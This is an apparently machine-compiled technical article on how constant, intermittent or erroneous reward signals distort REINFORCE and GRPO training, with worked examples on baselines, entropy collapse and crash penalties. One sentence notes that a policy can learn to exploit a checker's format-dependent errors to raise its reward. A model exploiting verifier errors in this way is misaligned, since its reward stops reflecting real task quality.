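# How failing or noisy reward signals distort REINFORCE training

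## Background: how REINFORCE uses a reward, and how the reward can fail

REINFORCE is a method for training a program that chooses at random among actions. The program tries an action and receives a score, and REINFORCE then makes that action more or less likely according to the score. Williams (1992) introduced the method for small neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Methods derived from it now train language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and design circuits.

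The policy is the probability distribution over actions that training changes. The reward oracle is the program that supplies the score, such as a circuit simulator, a suite of software tests, an answer checker, or a second model acting as judge. REINFORCE needs only a number from the oracle. Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the oracle can be a black box because the gradient runs through the policy's log-probabilities and never through the reward. This is convenient, but it also means that a number that a script filled in because the simulator crashed enters the update in the same way as one that measures quality.

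### Policy, update and baseline

Take a program that picks one of three circuit designs, A, B and C. It keeps one adjustable number, a logit z, for each design, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A language model does the same with many thousands of possible tokens instead of three designs. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

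After each sample, REINFORCE changes every parameter θ of the policy by

Δθ = step size × (reward − baseline) × ∂ log π(a) / ∂θ,

where a is the sampled action. For a softmax the last factor is simple. It equals 1 − π(a) for the logit of the sampled action, and −π(b) for the logit of any other action b. Suppose that designs A, B and C deserve rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, that the program happens to sample B, that the step size is 0.2, and that there is no baseline. The logit of B goes up by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.755, the other two logits go down a little, and the probability of B rises from 0.245 to 0.271.

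That looks odd, because B is a below-average choice for this policy, whose expected reward is about 0.79. Subtracting a number called a baseline from the reward before the update corrects this. With a baseline of 0.79, the same sample's reward becomes −0.29, and the update lowers the probability of B to about 0.23.

The baseline doesn't change the expected update, though, as long as it doesn't depend on the action just sampled. Its contribution is proportional to the derivative of Σ π(a), which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Williams proved that under this condition the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, whichever baseline the trainer picks. This guarantee applies only to the average, whereas a real run takes one sample (or one batch) at a time, and each step changes the policy from which the next sample comes. If reward minus baseline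 is positive for every action, each step is a committal update, which makes the sampled action more likely regardless of its quality.

The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Textbooks define the term more strictly, as how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same position. In the example, that is +0.21 for A, −0.29 for B and −0.79 for C. In language-model training, the term is used more loosely. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that what practitioners call advantage functions rarely match the textbook quantity and simply set how much each sampled output contributes to the gradient.

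Entropy measures how spread out the policy is:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

With natural logarithms, the example policy has an entropy of 0.83. An even split over three designs gives the maximum, 1.10, and a policy that always picks the same design has entropy zero.

### Groups of outputs

Much of the recent work on language models uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs, the oracle scores all of them, and every token of an output receives the advantage

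(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO computes the baseline from the group's rewards, so it doesn't need a second network trained to estimate one. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with two related methods that differ mainly in the baseline. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs in the group, and ReMax subtracts the reward of the output the model writes when it always picks its most likely token. GRPO also adopts clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio.

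If two outputs of eight pass and the oracle gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one output passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so one lucky output has seven times the weight of any other. Rewards of −1 and 1 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in offset and scale.

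If all eight outputs fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) states explicitly. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that this makes the reward-dependent part of the objective constant, so its gradient is exactly zero. Only a KL penalty (explained below), if the trainer uses one, still acts on that prompt. The same happens if all eight outputs pass.

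All-fail groups are common even when the oracle works perfectly. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model that solves a task once in twenty tries produces a mixed group only 34% of the time with a group size of eight, and 81% of the time with a group size of 32. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses one language model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate how often all attempts in a group would succeed or all would fail. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no gradient. About 11% would give none at any group size, because the model had solved them in either none or all of its 64 tries.

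So a constant failure value cancels in GRPO, but in plain REINFORCE it cancels only if the baseline happens to equal it. Otherwise, it causes an update at every step.

### The entropy bonus and the KL penalty

Trainers often add one or both of two terms to the quantity they maximise:

objective = expected reward + α × H(policy) − β × KL(policy, reference).

The first addition is the entropy bonus, with α setting its strength. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy:

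KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

It is zero when the two distributions agree. For the example policy and a reference that splits evenly over the three designs, it is 0.27, which is the maximum entropy of 1.10 minus the policy's 0.83. With an even reference, both terms therefore push the policy toward an even split. For a language model, the reference is usually the model as it stood before this training began, which is far from even, so the two terms push the policy toward different distributions.

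Methods also differ in where they apply the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO applies it directly in the loss, whereas the older practice with PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipping, is to subtract it from the reward token by token. A penalty in the loss stays separate from the advantages, so it alone drives the update when every output in a group fails. Subtracting the penalty from the reward makes it part of the advantage, so outputs that all fail can end up with different total rewards.

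### Five kinds of oracle failure

The simplest failure is an oracle that returns the same value for every action. When SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulators, cannot find a steady operating point for a circuit, it aborts with an error message, as *Reliable SPICE Simulations of Memristors, Memcapacitors and Meminductors* (2013) describes. That leaves no measurement to score, but the training script still has to supply a reward, and a fixed number is the obvious choice. If every simulation crashes, the policy receives only that number. The reward can also be constant without a crash. In *SAFTAC* (2026), a project that trains language models to design analog circuits, a design receives −1 if it fails a topology check, 1 if it meets every specification and 0 otherwise. A model that cannot yet produce a valid topology would receive −1 every time.

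A second kind of oracle returns real scores most of the time and a penalty at random. Language models that write code run it in sandboxes, isolated containers that can time out for reasons unrelated to the code. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that timeouts made about 6–7% of all the coding model's attempts invalid before its engineers fixed their storage system. Suppose the three-design program crashes on one try in ten, whichever design it picks, and each crash scores −1. Design A then averages 0.8 instead of 1, and B averages 0.35 instead of 0.5, but the order of the designs stays the same.

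The ranking of actions can change if the penalty applies to some actions more often than others. This can happen because some designs are hard to simulate. *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (2025) deals with evaluations that fail in parts of the design space because a solver does not converge or the geometry is infeasible. If the simulator crashes on 40% of attempts at A and never on B, A averages 0.2 while B stays at 0.5, so the worse design now has the higher average reward. Engineers who tune robot controllers by repeated experiment face the same problem, which they call crash constraints. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists a fixed penalty for crashed runs as a simple remedy, but notes that it may take considerable expertise to choose a penalty that keeps the objective smooth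 at the border between crashed and successful runs.

A reward can also vary independently of the action. The simplest example is a coin flip, which experimenters have used on purpose. A script that attaches scores to the wrong outputs would have much the same effect. Every action has the same average reward, as with a constant oracle, but the individual updates are quite different. Eight fair coin flips all agree less than 1% of the time, so with groups of eight outputs, GRPO computes non-zero advantages in nearly every group and uses them to update the policy.

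The last kind is a pass/fail checker that gets some share of its verdicts wrong. It can reject a correct output, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives J, a measure of how much information a verdict carries. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge, compared with zero for a coin flip, which has both error rates at one half.

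Fixed error rates are a simplification because they assume that a checker errs at random, with one probability for all right answers and another for all wrong ones. Real string-matching errors depend on the answer's format. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one checker configuration's failures on answers it should have handled. A policy can learn to avoid such errors, or to exploit those that raise its reward, but it can't do either with random errors.

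### Failures of the output and failures of the infrastructure

A crash is sometimes the fault of the agent's output and should be scored as a failure. Pu and colleagues trained an agent that writes and runs Python code. If the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory allowance, the attempt scored 0, like any wrong answer. If the server killed a process because a different attempt on the same machine had taken the memory, they discarded the attempt. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents in remote sandboxes, likewise discards attempts that end in a connection error or a failed start-up.

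In GRPO, it matters whether a crashed attempt is dropped before or after the advantages are computed. Suppose a group of four attempts has two passes, one real failure and one server crash. If the crash is removed before scoring, the mean reward of the remaining three is 0.67, the passes get +0.71 each and the failure gets −1.41, so the advantages sum to zero. If the crash is scored as 0 and only its own update is dropped afterwards, the passes get +1 each and the failure gets −1. The remaining advantages then sum to +1, because the false failure has changed the advantages of the other three attempts. Pu and colleagues drop crashed attempts before scoring for this reason.

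In borderline cases, deciding whether the model or the sandbox caused a failure is guesswork. A timeout may mean an endless loop or an overloaded machine, and Pu and colleagues describe their own rule for telling the two apart as a heuristic that can err either way. When the KAT-Coder engineers audited early training attempts, they found that roughly 16% had at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model.

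### What "premature" means

Successful training lowers entropy, because a program that has correctly learned that A is the best design should pick A nearly every time. If the program gives one design a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.11 whichever design it favours, but the expected reward is 0.985 if it favours A and 0.015 if it favours C.

Bista describes premature collapse as a policy putting very high probability on a few actions before it has explored enough alternatives. So entropy collapse is premature when entropy nears zero while the policy's true expected reward is still far below what it could reach. Entropy alone cannot show that a collapse is premature. For example, Pu and colleagues trained seven variants of their agent, which finished with entropies from 0.036 to 0.217, and all seven had a final training reward above 0.93. Gupta and Joshi advise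 against relying on entropy as a sign of a healthy run.

Vanishing gradients are ambiguous in the same way. In Bay and Yearick's simulated GRPO run, the share of groups with no gradient rose towards 100% because the policy had mastered nearly every problem. A simulator that marks every output as a failure also leaves every group with no gradient, starting from the first step.

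## Theory: what a reward that never varies does to the policy

When a broken simulator gives every design the same score, plain REINFORCE, unlike GRPO, usually keeps updating the policy. The expected update is zero, but the updates in a single run can still change the policy a lot.

### Zero on average, but not step by step

Write c for the constant reward. The expected gradient is

Σ π(a) × c × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ = c × Σ ∂π(a)/∂θ = c × ∂(Σ π(a))/∂θ = 0.

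The first step uses the identity π × ∂ log π = ∂π, and the rest is the same argument that shows a baseline doesn't change the average update. The proof doesn't depend on the number of actions or on how the policy computes its probabilities, so it holds for both a language model and the three-design program. A reward of −1 with no baseline produces the same updates as a reward of 0 with a baseline of 1.

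For the single updates, take two actions and one logit θ, so that the first action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With step size α and no baseline, θ changes by

- αc(1 − p) if the program samples the first action, which happens with probability p
- −αcp if it samples the second action, which happens with probability 1 − p.

The mean and variance of this step are

mean = p × αc(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αcp = 0

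variance = p × α²c²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × α²c²p² = α²c²p(1 − p).

Because c is squared in the variance, constant rewards of +1 and −1 produce equally noisy training, but the shape of the noise differs. With p = 0.7, α = 0.1 and c = 1, θ goes up by 0.03 with probability 0.7 and down by 0.07 with probability 0.3. With c = −1, the steps have the same sizes and probabilities but opposite signs. The third moment of the step, α³c³p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), measures this asymmetry and is the lowest moment that changes sign with c.

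Averaging the update over a batch of N samples divides the variance by N. That slows the movement but doesn't stop it.

### A random walk that spends its time near certainty

The derivation that follows is original here and has no published source. It asks what these steps do to the policy's entropy. Expanding the entropy H to second order in the step gives

expected change in H ≈ −½ α²c² p²(1 − p)² [1 − θ(2p − 1)].

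The sign of c has no effect at this order. It first appears in the third-order term, which contains α³c³ and is therefore negligible when the step size is small. The bracket is positive when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82, so expected entropy falls in that range and rises outside it.

The policy swings endlessly between near-certainty on the first action and near-certainty on the second, rather than hovering around 0.18 or 0.82. The logit θ is a martingale, meaning a process whose average next step is always zero. A martingale with bounded steps either settles at a finite value or repeatedly swings arbitrarily far in both directions. Here θ can't settle, because its steps have a non-zero size at any finite value. This holds for any fixed step size and for either sign of c.

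In the limit of small steps, θ behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, except that it runs at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). Compared with its speed at p = 0.5, it is about 25 times slower at p = 0.99 and 2,500 times slower at p = 0.9999. The walk therefore spends more time where the policy is nearly deterministic. The long-run time it spends around a value of θ is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows roughly like e^|θ|. The integral of this quantity is finite over any bounded range of θ, such as the range where p is between 0.01 and 0.99, but infinite over all θ, so the share of time that the policy spends in the bounded range tends to zero.

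This result is compatible with the second-order formula. Expected entropy rises near the extremes, but very slowly because the steps there are so small.

The same approximation tells us how long the first collapse takes. From an even start, the average number of updates before either action reaches a probability q is

(2K² + 4 cosh K − 4) / (α²c²), where K = log(q/(1 − q)).

With α = 0.1 and c = ±1, the probability of one action reaches 90% after about 2,400 updates, 99% after about 24,000 and 99.9% after about 209,000. The number of updates is inversely proportional to α², so with α = 1, reaching 99% takes about 240, although the small-step approximation is rough at that step size. An outage can therefore do a lot of damage if it is long and the step size is large, but a short one at a modest step size does little.

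If both actions start with equal probability, each is equally likely to reach 0.99 first. If the first action starts at 0.7, it has a 0.59 chance of reaching 0.99 before the second does. This small edge comes from the policy's initial preference and is unrelated to the action's quality. In a neural network, the same noise is spread over parameters that many outputs share, so the two-action walk explains the mechanism but can't predict how long a real model would take to settle on one action.

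A policy that has become nearly certain of bad actions can be slow to recover after the oracle is repaired. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, show that both the expected gradient and its variance vanish for such a policy, even if the rewards are noisy, so it has neither a signal nor random movement to help it escape. In the two-action case, suppose the repaired oracle gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The expected step is then αp(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. With α = 0.1, a policy that follows the average path needs about 1,100 updates to get back to an even split from p = 0.01, and about 10,000 from p = 0.001.

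### Three actions, and a penalty that narrows the policy

With three or more actions, a penalty can do something that looks wrong at first. Suppose the three-design program has the policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over A, B and C, with an entropy of 0.80. The step size is 1, there is no baseline, and every sample gets the same reward. One update then leads to one of these policies:

| Sampled design | Chance | Policy after reward +1 | Entropy | Policy after reward −1 | Entropy |
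|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.39, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.88, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.46, 0.22, 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | | 0.79 |

With a step size of 1, expected entropy falls by about 0.05 when the reward is always +1 and by less than 0.01 when it is always −1. The large step size exaggerates this difference. With a step size of 0.1, expected entropy falls by roughly 0.00025 for either reward.

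When the program samples C, the rarest design, and receives −1, entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.52. The update lowers C's logit by 0.9 and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, A's by 0.7 and B's by 0.2. A, the most likely design, therefore gains all the probability that C loses and some of B's as well. B's probability ends at 0.14, below where it started, although its logit went up.

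A penalty on A has the opposite effect and spreads the policy out. Because the program samples A most often, the two effects nearly cancel on average. They would not cancel if the oracle penalised only unusual designs. Whether an update narrows the policy therefore depends on both the sign of the advantage and how likely the sampled action was. The covariance rule for entropy makes this relationship precise.

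### Where the sign decides the outcome

The sign matters far more in a relative of REINFORCE called the natural policy gradient. Ordinary gradient steps depend on how the designer happened to write the policy in terms of its parameters. The natural gradient removes this dependence by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to each parameter. For a softmax policy the result is simple. The update adds

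α × (reward − baseline) / π(a)

to the logit of the sampled action a and leaves the other logits alone. Dividing by π(a) makes updates on rare actions very large.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, used this method to separate the sign of the advantage from the noise in the gradient. A baseline is usually subtracted to reduce the gradient's variance, which is a parabola in the baseline with its minimum at some value b*. Baselines of b* + ½ and b* − ½ therefore give gradients with the same mean and variance, and standard optimisation theory would predict similar training.

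Chung and colleagues tried both baselines on a problem with three actions, which have fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with about 88% of its probability on the worst action and 0.6% on the best. With the higher baseline, all 15 plotted runs ended on the best action. With the lower baseline, and with b* itself, some runs put nearly all their probability on the second-best action and stayed there. The researchers call the behaviour under a low baseline committal, because most advantages are positive.

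Their Proposition 1 proves that this can be permanent. With two actions that pay 1 and 0, a fixed negative baseline and a fixed step size, the program has a positive probability of picking the worse action forever. Each time it picks that action, the logit moves toward it by at least α|b|, where α is the step size and b is the baseline. After t such picks in a row, the chance of sampling the better action has shrunk at least as fast as e^(−α|b|t). These chances add up to a finite total, so the program may never sample the better action again. In simulations with a baseline of −1 and 100 runs of 200 steps each, the share of runs that got stuck on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

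Proposition 2 moves the baseline by an amount ε away from b* in the same two-action problem:

- If ε is below −1, the policy can converge to the worse action.
- If ε lies between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better action in probability.
- If ε is 1 or more, the policy comes as close to the better action as one likes at some point, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

Shifts of −1.5 and +1.5 give identical variance, yet only the first can trap the policy.

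Theorem 1 shows that, in the three-action problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the minimum-variance baseline can make the policy converge permanently on the wrong action, while another baseline with more variance makes it converge on the best action with probability 1. This second baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so only the best action has a positive advantage. The minimum-variance baseline can drop below 0.7, and then sampling the second-best action also makes that action more likely.

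The sign matters a lot here, although it barely matters in plain REINFORCE. To explain why, the following table compares the two methods under a constant reward, where c is the reward minus the baseline and the first of two actions has a probability p close to 1.

| | Plain REINFORCE | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Step after sampling the likely action | αc(1 − p), close to zero | αc/p, close to αc |
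| Step after sampling the unlikely action | −αcp, close to −αc | −αc/(1 − p), without limit as p approaches 1 |
| Variance of the step | α²c²p(1 − p) | α²c²/(p(1 − p)) |

Plain REINFORCE and the natural gradient both have an average step of zero. In plain REINFORCE, a positive c pushes the policy deeper into the corner only by tiny amounts, and an unlikely sample occasionally brings it back. In the natural gradient, every sample of the likely action adds at least αc to θ. An enormous step back on each sample of the unlikely action balances these increases on average, but the probability of sampling that action falls exponentially as θ grows, so the step back may never occur in a given run.

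When the constant reward c is negative, each sample of the likely action moves the policy out of the corner by at least α|c|. A rare sample of the unlikely action can push it far back in, and it then starts to move out again. A constant failure reward of −1 with no baseline therefore keeps a natural-gradient policy moving, while a constant +1 can stop it from changing.

A small-step approximation misses the effect of the constant's sign. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, describe the natural policy gradient on two actions as a drift plus a diffusion. They compare it to a population of competing genotypes, where the difference between the two rewards acts like natural selection and the remaining terms act like mutation and random genetic drift. When the rewards are equal, selection disappears and the other two remain. But the reward minus the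 baseline appears only as a square in the leading terms of their formulas, so positive and negative constants of equal size give the same result. The approximation assumes small steps, and near a corner a step of αc/(1 − p) is not small.

With Garg and colleagues' alternate estimator, the sign of reward − baseline matters even on average. The estimator adds α × (reward − baseline) to the logit of the sampled action and leaves the other logits unchanged. Its average update matches REINFORCE's only if the baseline equals the policy's expected reward. If every action has the same reward and the baseline is lower, the logit of the most likely action grows fastest, and the average update moves the policy away from equal action probabilities. If the baseline is higher, the average update moves the policy toward equal probabilities, provided the steps are small. Garg and colleagues exploit this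 by starting with a baseline that is too high.

### How quickly a method commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned Chung and colleagues' observation into a number. Imagine that the program samples the same action a at every step, and watch how fast the remaining probability 1 − π(a) shrinks. The committal rate is the largest exponent κ for which it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ. Formally,

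κ = sup { x ≥ 0 : limsup t^x × [1 − π_t(a)] < ∞ }.

They prove that a method can be certain of reaching the best action only if κ is at most 1 for every worse action. The probability of sampling only a worse action a forever is the product of π_t(a) over all steps. If 1 − π_t(a) shrinks like 1/t, its sum over time is infinite, so the product is zero and the method will eventually sample another action. If it shrinks like 1/t², the sum is finite and the method may never do so.

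Plain REINFORCE with positive rewards has a committal rate of exactly 1. In the two-action case with a constant reward c, each step adds αc(1 − p) to θ, so the remaining probability, 1 − p, is about 1/(αct) after t steps. The natural policy gradient adds at least αc each step, so the remaining probability falls exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that, with positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient can settle on any action, however bad. Their analysis assumes noiseless rewards.

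A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient. Mei and colleagues give two examples of methods that avoid getting stuck but still never learn. One doesn't change its parameters at all, which is what GRPO does when every sample in a group fails. The other is the natural policy gradient with a baseline above every reward. Each update lowers the probability of the sampled action, so the policy keeps changing without converging.

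They also prove that if a method commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse one, it can't both be certain of success and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. They regard the popular TRPO and PPO as descendants of the natural gradient, so they suggest that this trade-off is why practical methods give such different results with different random seeds.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient method reaches the best action with probability 1 when the baseline equals the policy's current expected reward, provided that the step size adapts suitably when rewards are noisy. The variance of the gradient is still unbounded, so lower variance can't explain why the baseline helps. It helps by making the updates less aggressive. With a constant reward c, this baseline equals c, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't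 change. In practice, a trainer has to estimate the baseline, and the estimate can lag behind the true value.

### What changes when the reward carries information

Plain REINFORCE recovers from unlucky samples if the oracle gives the actions different rewards. Chung and colleagues proved this for two actions, with any bounded baseline. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any number of actions. With a small constant step size, the probability of the best action tends to 1, and the shortfall in expected reward shrinks like 1/t. The proof uses two properties that the two-action example also has: the noise shrinks near the corners, and no action's probability can fall faster than about 1/t, so the program tries every action infinitely often.

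*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the condition that the step size be small. However, it guarantees only that the policy will find the best action eventually, and the paper's simulations show that this can take a very long time. They use four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ten runs of a million steps at each step size. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run quickly found the best action. At 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The policies in those runs had put almost all their probability on a worse action. Chung and colleagues likewise saw plain-gradient runs with a low baseline fail to find the best action in the time available, even though in theory they would eventually find it.

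Both convergence proofs for any number of actions assume that no two actions have the same average reward. A constant reward gives every action the same average, so the proofs don't apply, and the policy follows the random walk instead.

Between a dead oracle and a good one lies a reward that is nearly constant. The random-walk calculation extends to this case, again as a derivation made here. Let the first action pay c + Δ and the second pay c, with Δ small. The average step is now αΔp(1 − p), while the variance is still about α²c²p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) cancels in their ratio, which is Δ/(αc²) everywhere. From an even start, the probability that the better action ever falls to 1% is then about

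exp(−9.2 × Δ / (αc²)).

With α = 0.1, c = 1 and no baseline, the probability that the policy first becomes nearly certain of the worse action is about 0.0001 if Δ is 0.1, but 0.40 if Δ is 0.01, although it will eventually recover. A baseline of 0.9 replaces c² with 0.01 and makes the risk negligible. So a constant offset in the reward can mask a small real difference, even though it has no effect on the expected gradient.

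Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, finds a similar effect from noisy rewards when there are many actions. In the paper's example, two actions are nearly tied at the top and all the others are much worse. As the policy drops the bad actions, it also drifts more or less at random toward one of the top two, and it may end up putting almost all its probability on the wrong one by the time the bad actions are gone. To avoid this, the step size must be of the order of Δ², where Δ is the gap between the top two. With only two actions, a step size a little below Δ is small enough. For a gap of 0.01, that means a step size of roughly 0.0001 with many actions, compared with roughly 0.01 with two. Lattimore proves the result for a continuous-time version of the algorithm and believes, without proof, that this version approximates the ordinary one well.

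### A dispute about repeated updates

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) instead attribute collapse to the update equation itself, arguing that policy gradient methods can reinforce the same event without limit. Their example is a language model that completes a sentence with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The baseline is a learned value that is set to the latest reward after every sample, and each update adds the advantage to the logit of the sampled word. This is the same rule as Garg and colleagues' alternate estimator.

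The value starts at 0 and the policy at 50:50. The model samples "wedding", gets an advantage of 1, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 0.73. It then samples "party", which has an advantage of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 0.82. A second "party" has an advantage of zero. The next "wedding" has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the value has dropped to 0.5, and its probability rises to 0.88. Each further alternation widens the gap between the two probabilities, so the model ends up almost certain of "wedding" although the rewards differ by only 0.5.

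They propose subtracting a separate learned value for each action, so that an action stops producing updates once the model can predict its reward. In the example, "wedding" would then settle at about 62%. A constant reward would have no further effect after the program had sampled each action once. However, the policy would no longer maximise reward, even with unlimited training.

One test of the idea used a very small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. The modified method kept a mixed strategy, but its results varied between trials, and the policy seemed to drift slowly toward choosing at random.

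One commenter replied that insufficient exploration, not the oscillating value, causes the collapse, because the policy becomes greedy based on what it has seen so far. The value oscillates because the example sets its learning rate to 1. The commenter added that near-certainty is desirable once the best action is known. TurnTrout answered that the modified method converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillation does cause the collapse in the example.

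The convergence proofs support the commenter's general point. In *Small steps no more*, the policy converges to always choosing the best action without a learned value, so runaway logits don't require an oscillating baseline. Neither collapse in the post is premature, since "wedding" does earn a higher reward and alternating was the best strategy. The post's stronger case is an output that would earn a reward of 2 but that the model has never tried. As the probability of "wedding" rises, the model becomes less likely to try that output, which is the exploration problem the commenter describes.

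Another commenter pointed out that researchers had already tried action-dependent baselines in a method called Q-Prop, and that later work traced its benefit to a bug in the implementation. According to a footnote to *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, later evidence suggested that training on human feedback was less responsible for the repetitive output of language models than TurnTrout's original argument implied.

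## Theory: failure penalties mixed with real scores

An oracle that fails only some of the time returns real scores on the other tries. Suppose that action a has the true score s(a), that its evaluation fails with probability f(a), and that the training script records −c for a failure. The average reward of a is then

(1 − f(a)) × s(a) − f(a) × c = s(a) − f(a) × (s(a) + c).

The right-hand side is the loss from failures, which equals the failure rate times the gap between the true score and the penalty. At the same failure rate, a good design therefore loses more than a bad one.

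### Equal failure rates

If f is the same for every action, so is the term −f × c, which therefore drops out of the expected gradient, as a baseline does. The expected gradient is then exactly (1 − f) times the gradient under a working oracle, but estimates of it can be much noisier.

A simple example has two designs that score 1 and 0.5, a policy that picks each half the time, and a baseline equal to the policy's average reward. Without failures, sampling either design moves the logit θ toward the better one by 0.125 times the learning rate, so the updates have no noise. If one try in ten crashes and scores −1, the average update drops only to 0.11 in the same units, but each crash moves θ by 0.79, away from whichever design crashed. The standard deviation of the update rises from zero to 0.27, and the trainer has to average about six samples to bring the noise below the average update.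 A harsher penalty only adds noise. If a crash scores −10, the average update is still 0.11, but a single crash moves θ by 4.8.

### A better design that fails more often

Now let the failure rates differ, and give the three designs new scores:

| Design | True score | Failure rate | Average reward if a failure scores −1 | Average reward if a failure scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 60% | −0.20 | 0.40 |
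| B | 0.6 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of −1, the best design has the lowest average reward. Because the three averages differ, the convergence proofs for plain REINFORCE apply. They guarantee that the policy eventually settles on B, and a better optimiser would only make this happen sooner.

Recording 0 instead of −1 for a failed run moves A from last place to second, behind B. Zero is still a penalty when working designs earn positive scores. A ranks first only if that score is above 0.31.

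*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments. When an environment breaks and returns a zero as if it were a grade, the model trains on it as a real outcome. These zeros are more common after some kinds of behaviour than others, so they bias learning as well as adding noise.

### When avoiding failure is the right lesson

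Settling on B is correct if 60% of the circuits built to design A really don't work and a broken circuit is as bad as the penalty implies. In that case, comparing B's 0.52 with A's −0.20 is fair. But if the simulator's solver fails on circuits that would work once built, the penalties distort training. The policy then learns to favor circuits this simulator can handle, and its true score is 0.4 lower as a result.

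Plain REINFORCE also recovers slowly here once the simulator works again. With the same step size of 0.1 and only A and B to choose from, the average path from a probability of 0.01 back to 0.5 takes about 2,700 updates, compared with 1,100 after a complete outage, because the true scores differ by only 0.4.

*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes training a model to write chip designs and GPU code, where some failures came from the test infrastructure rather than the model. In one case, a test program tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's design, so the failure gave no information about the design. Scoring such failures as zero penalises whole families of tasks and makes a broken tool look the same as a skill the model lacks. When a run hits one of a fixed list of known infrastructure faults, the developers' system retries it before excluding it.

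Leaving the run out affects the other outputs differently from giving it a number. Suppose that a GRPO group of eight has two passes, two real failures and four crashes:

| Treatment of the four crashes | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a real failure | Advantage of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Scored −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
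| Scored at the mean of the other four | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Scoring crashes as −1 lowers the group's average, so real failures score above it and the update makes them more likely. *iCoder-27B* points out that giving crashes the group's mean score instead shrinks the standard deviation, which inflates the advantages of the valid outputs.

In plain REINFORCE, skipping the update for a failed run is the same as giving it an advantage of zero. An action's average advantage becomes (1 − f(a)) × (s(a) − baseline), which has the right sign whatever the failure rate. If the baseline is the average score of completed runs, a policy that has settled on B will start moving back toward A, although A's crashes slow the move.

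Skipping failed outputs also has a weakness, because a program that always crashes or hangs never receives a negative advantage. Training therefore penalizes a program that finishes with a below-average score but not one that fails.

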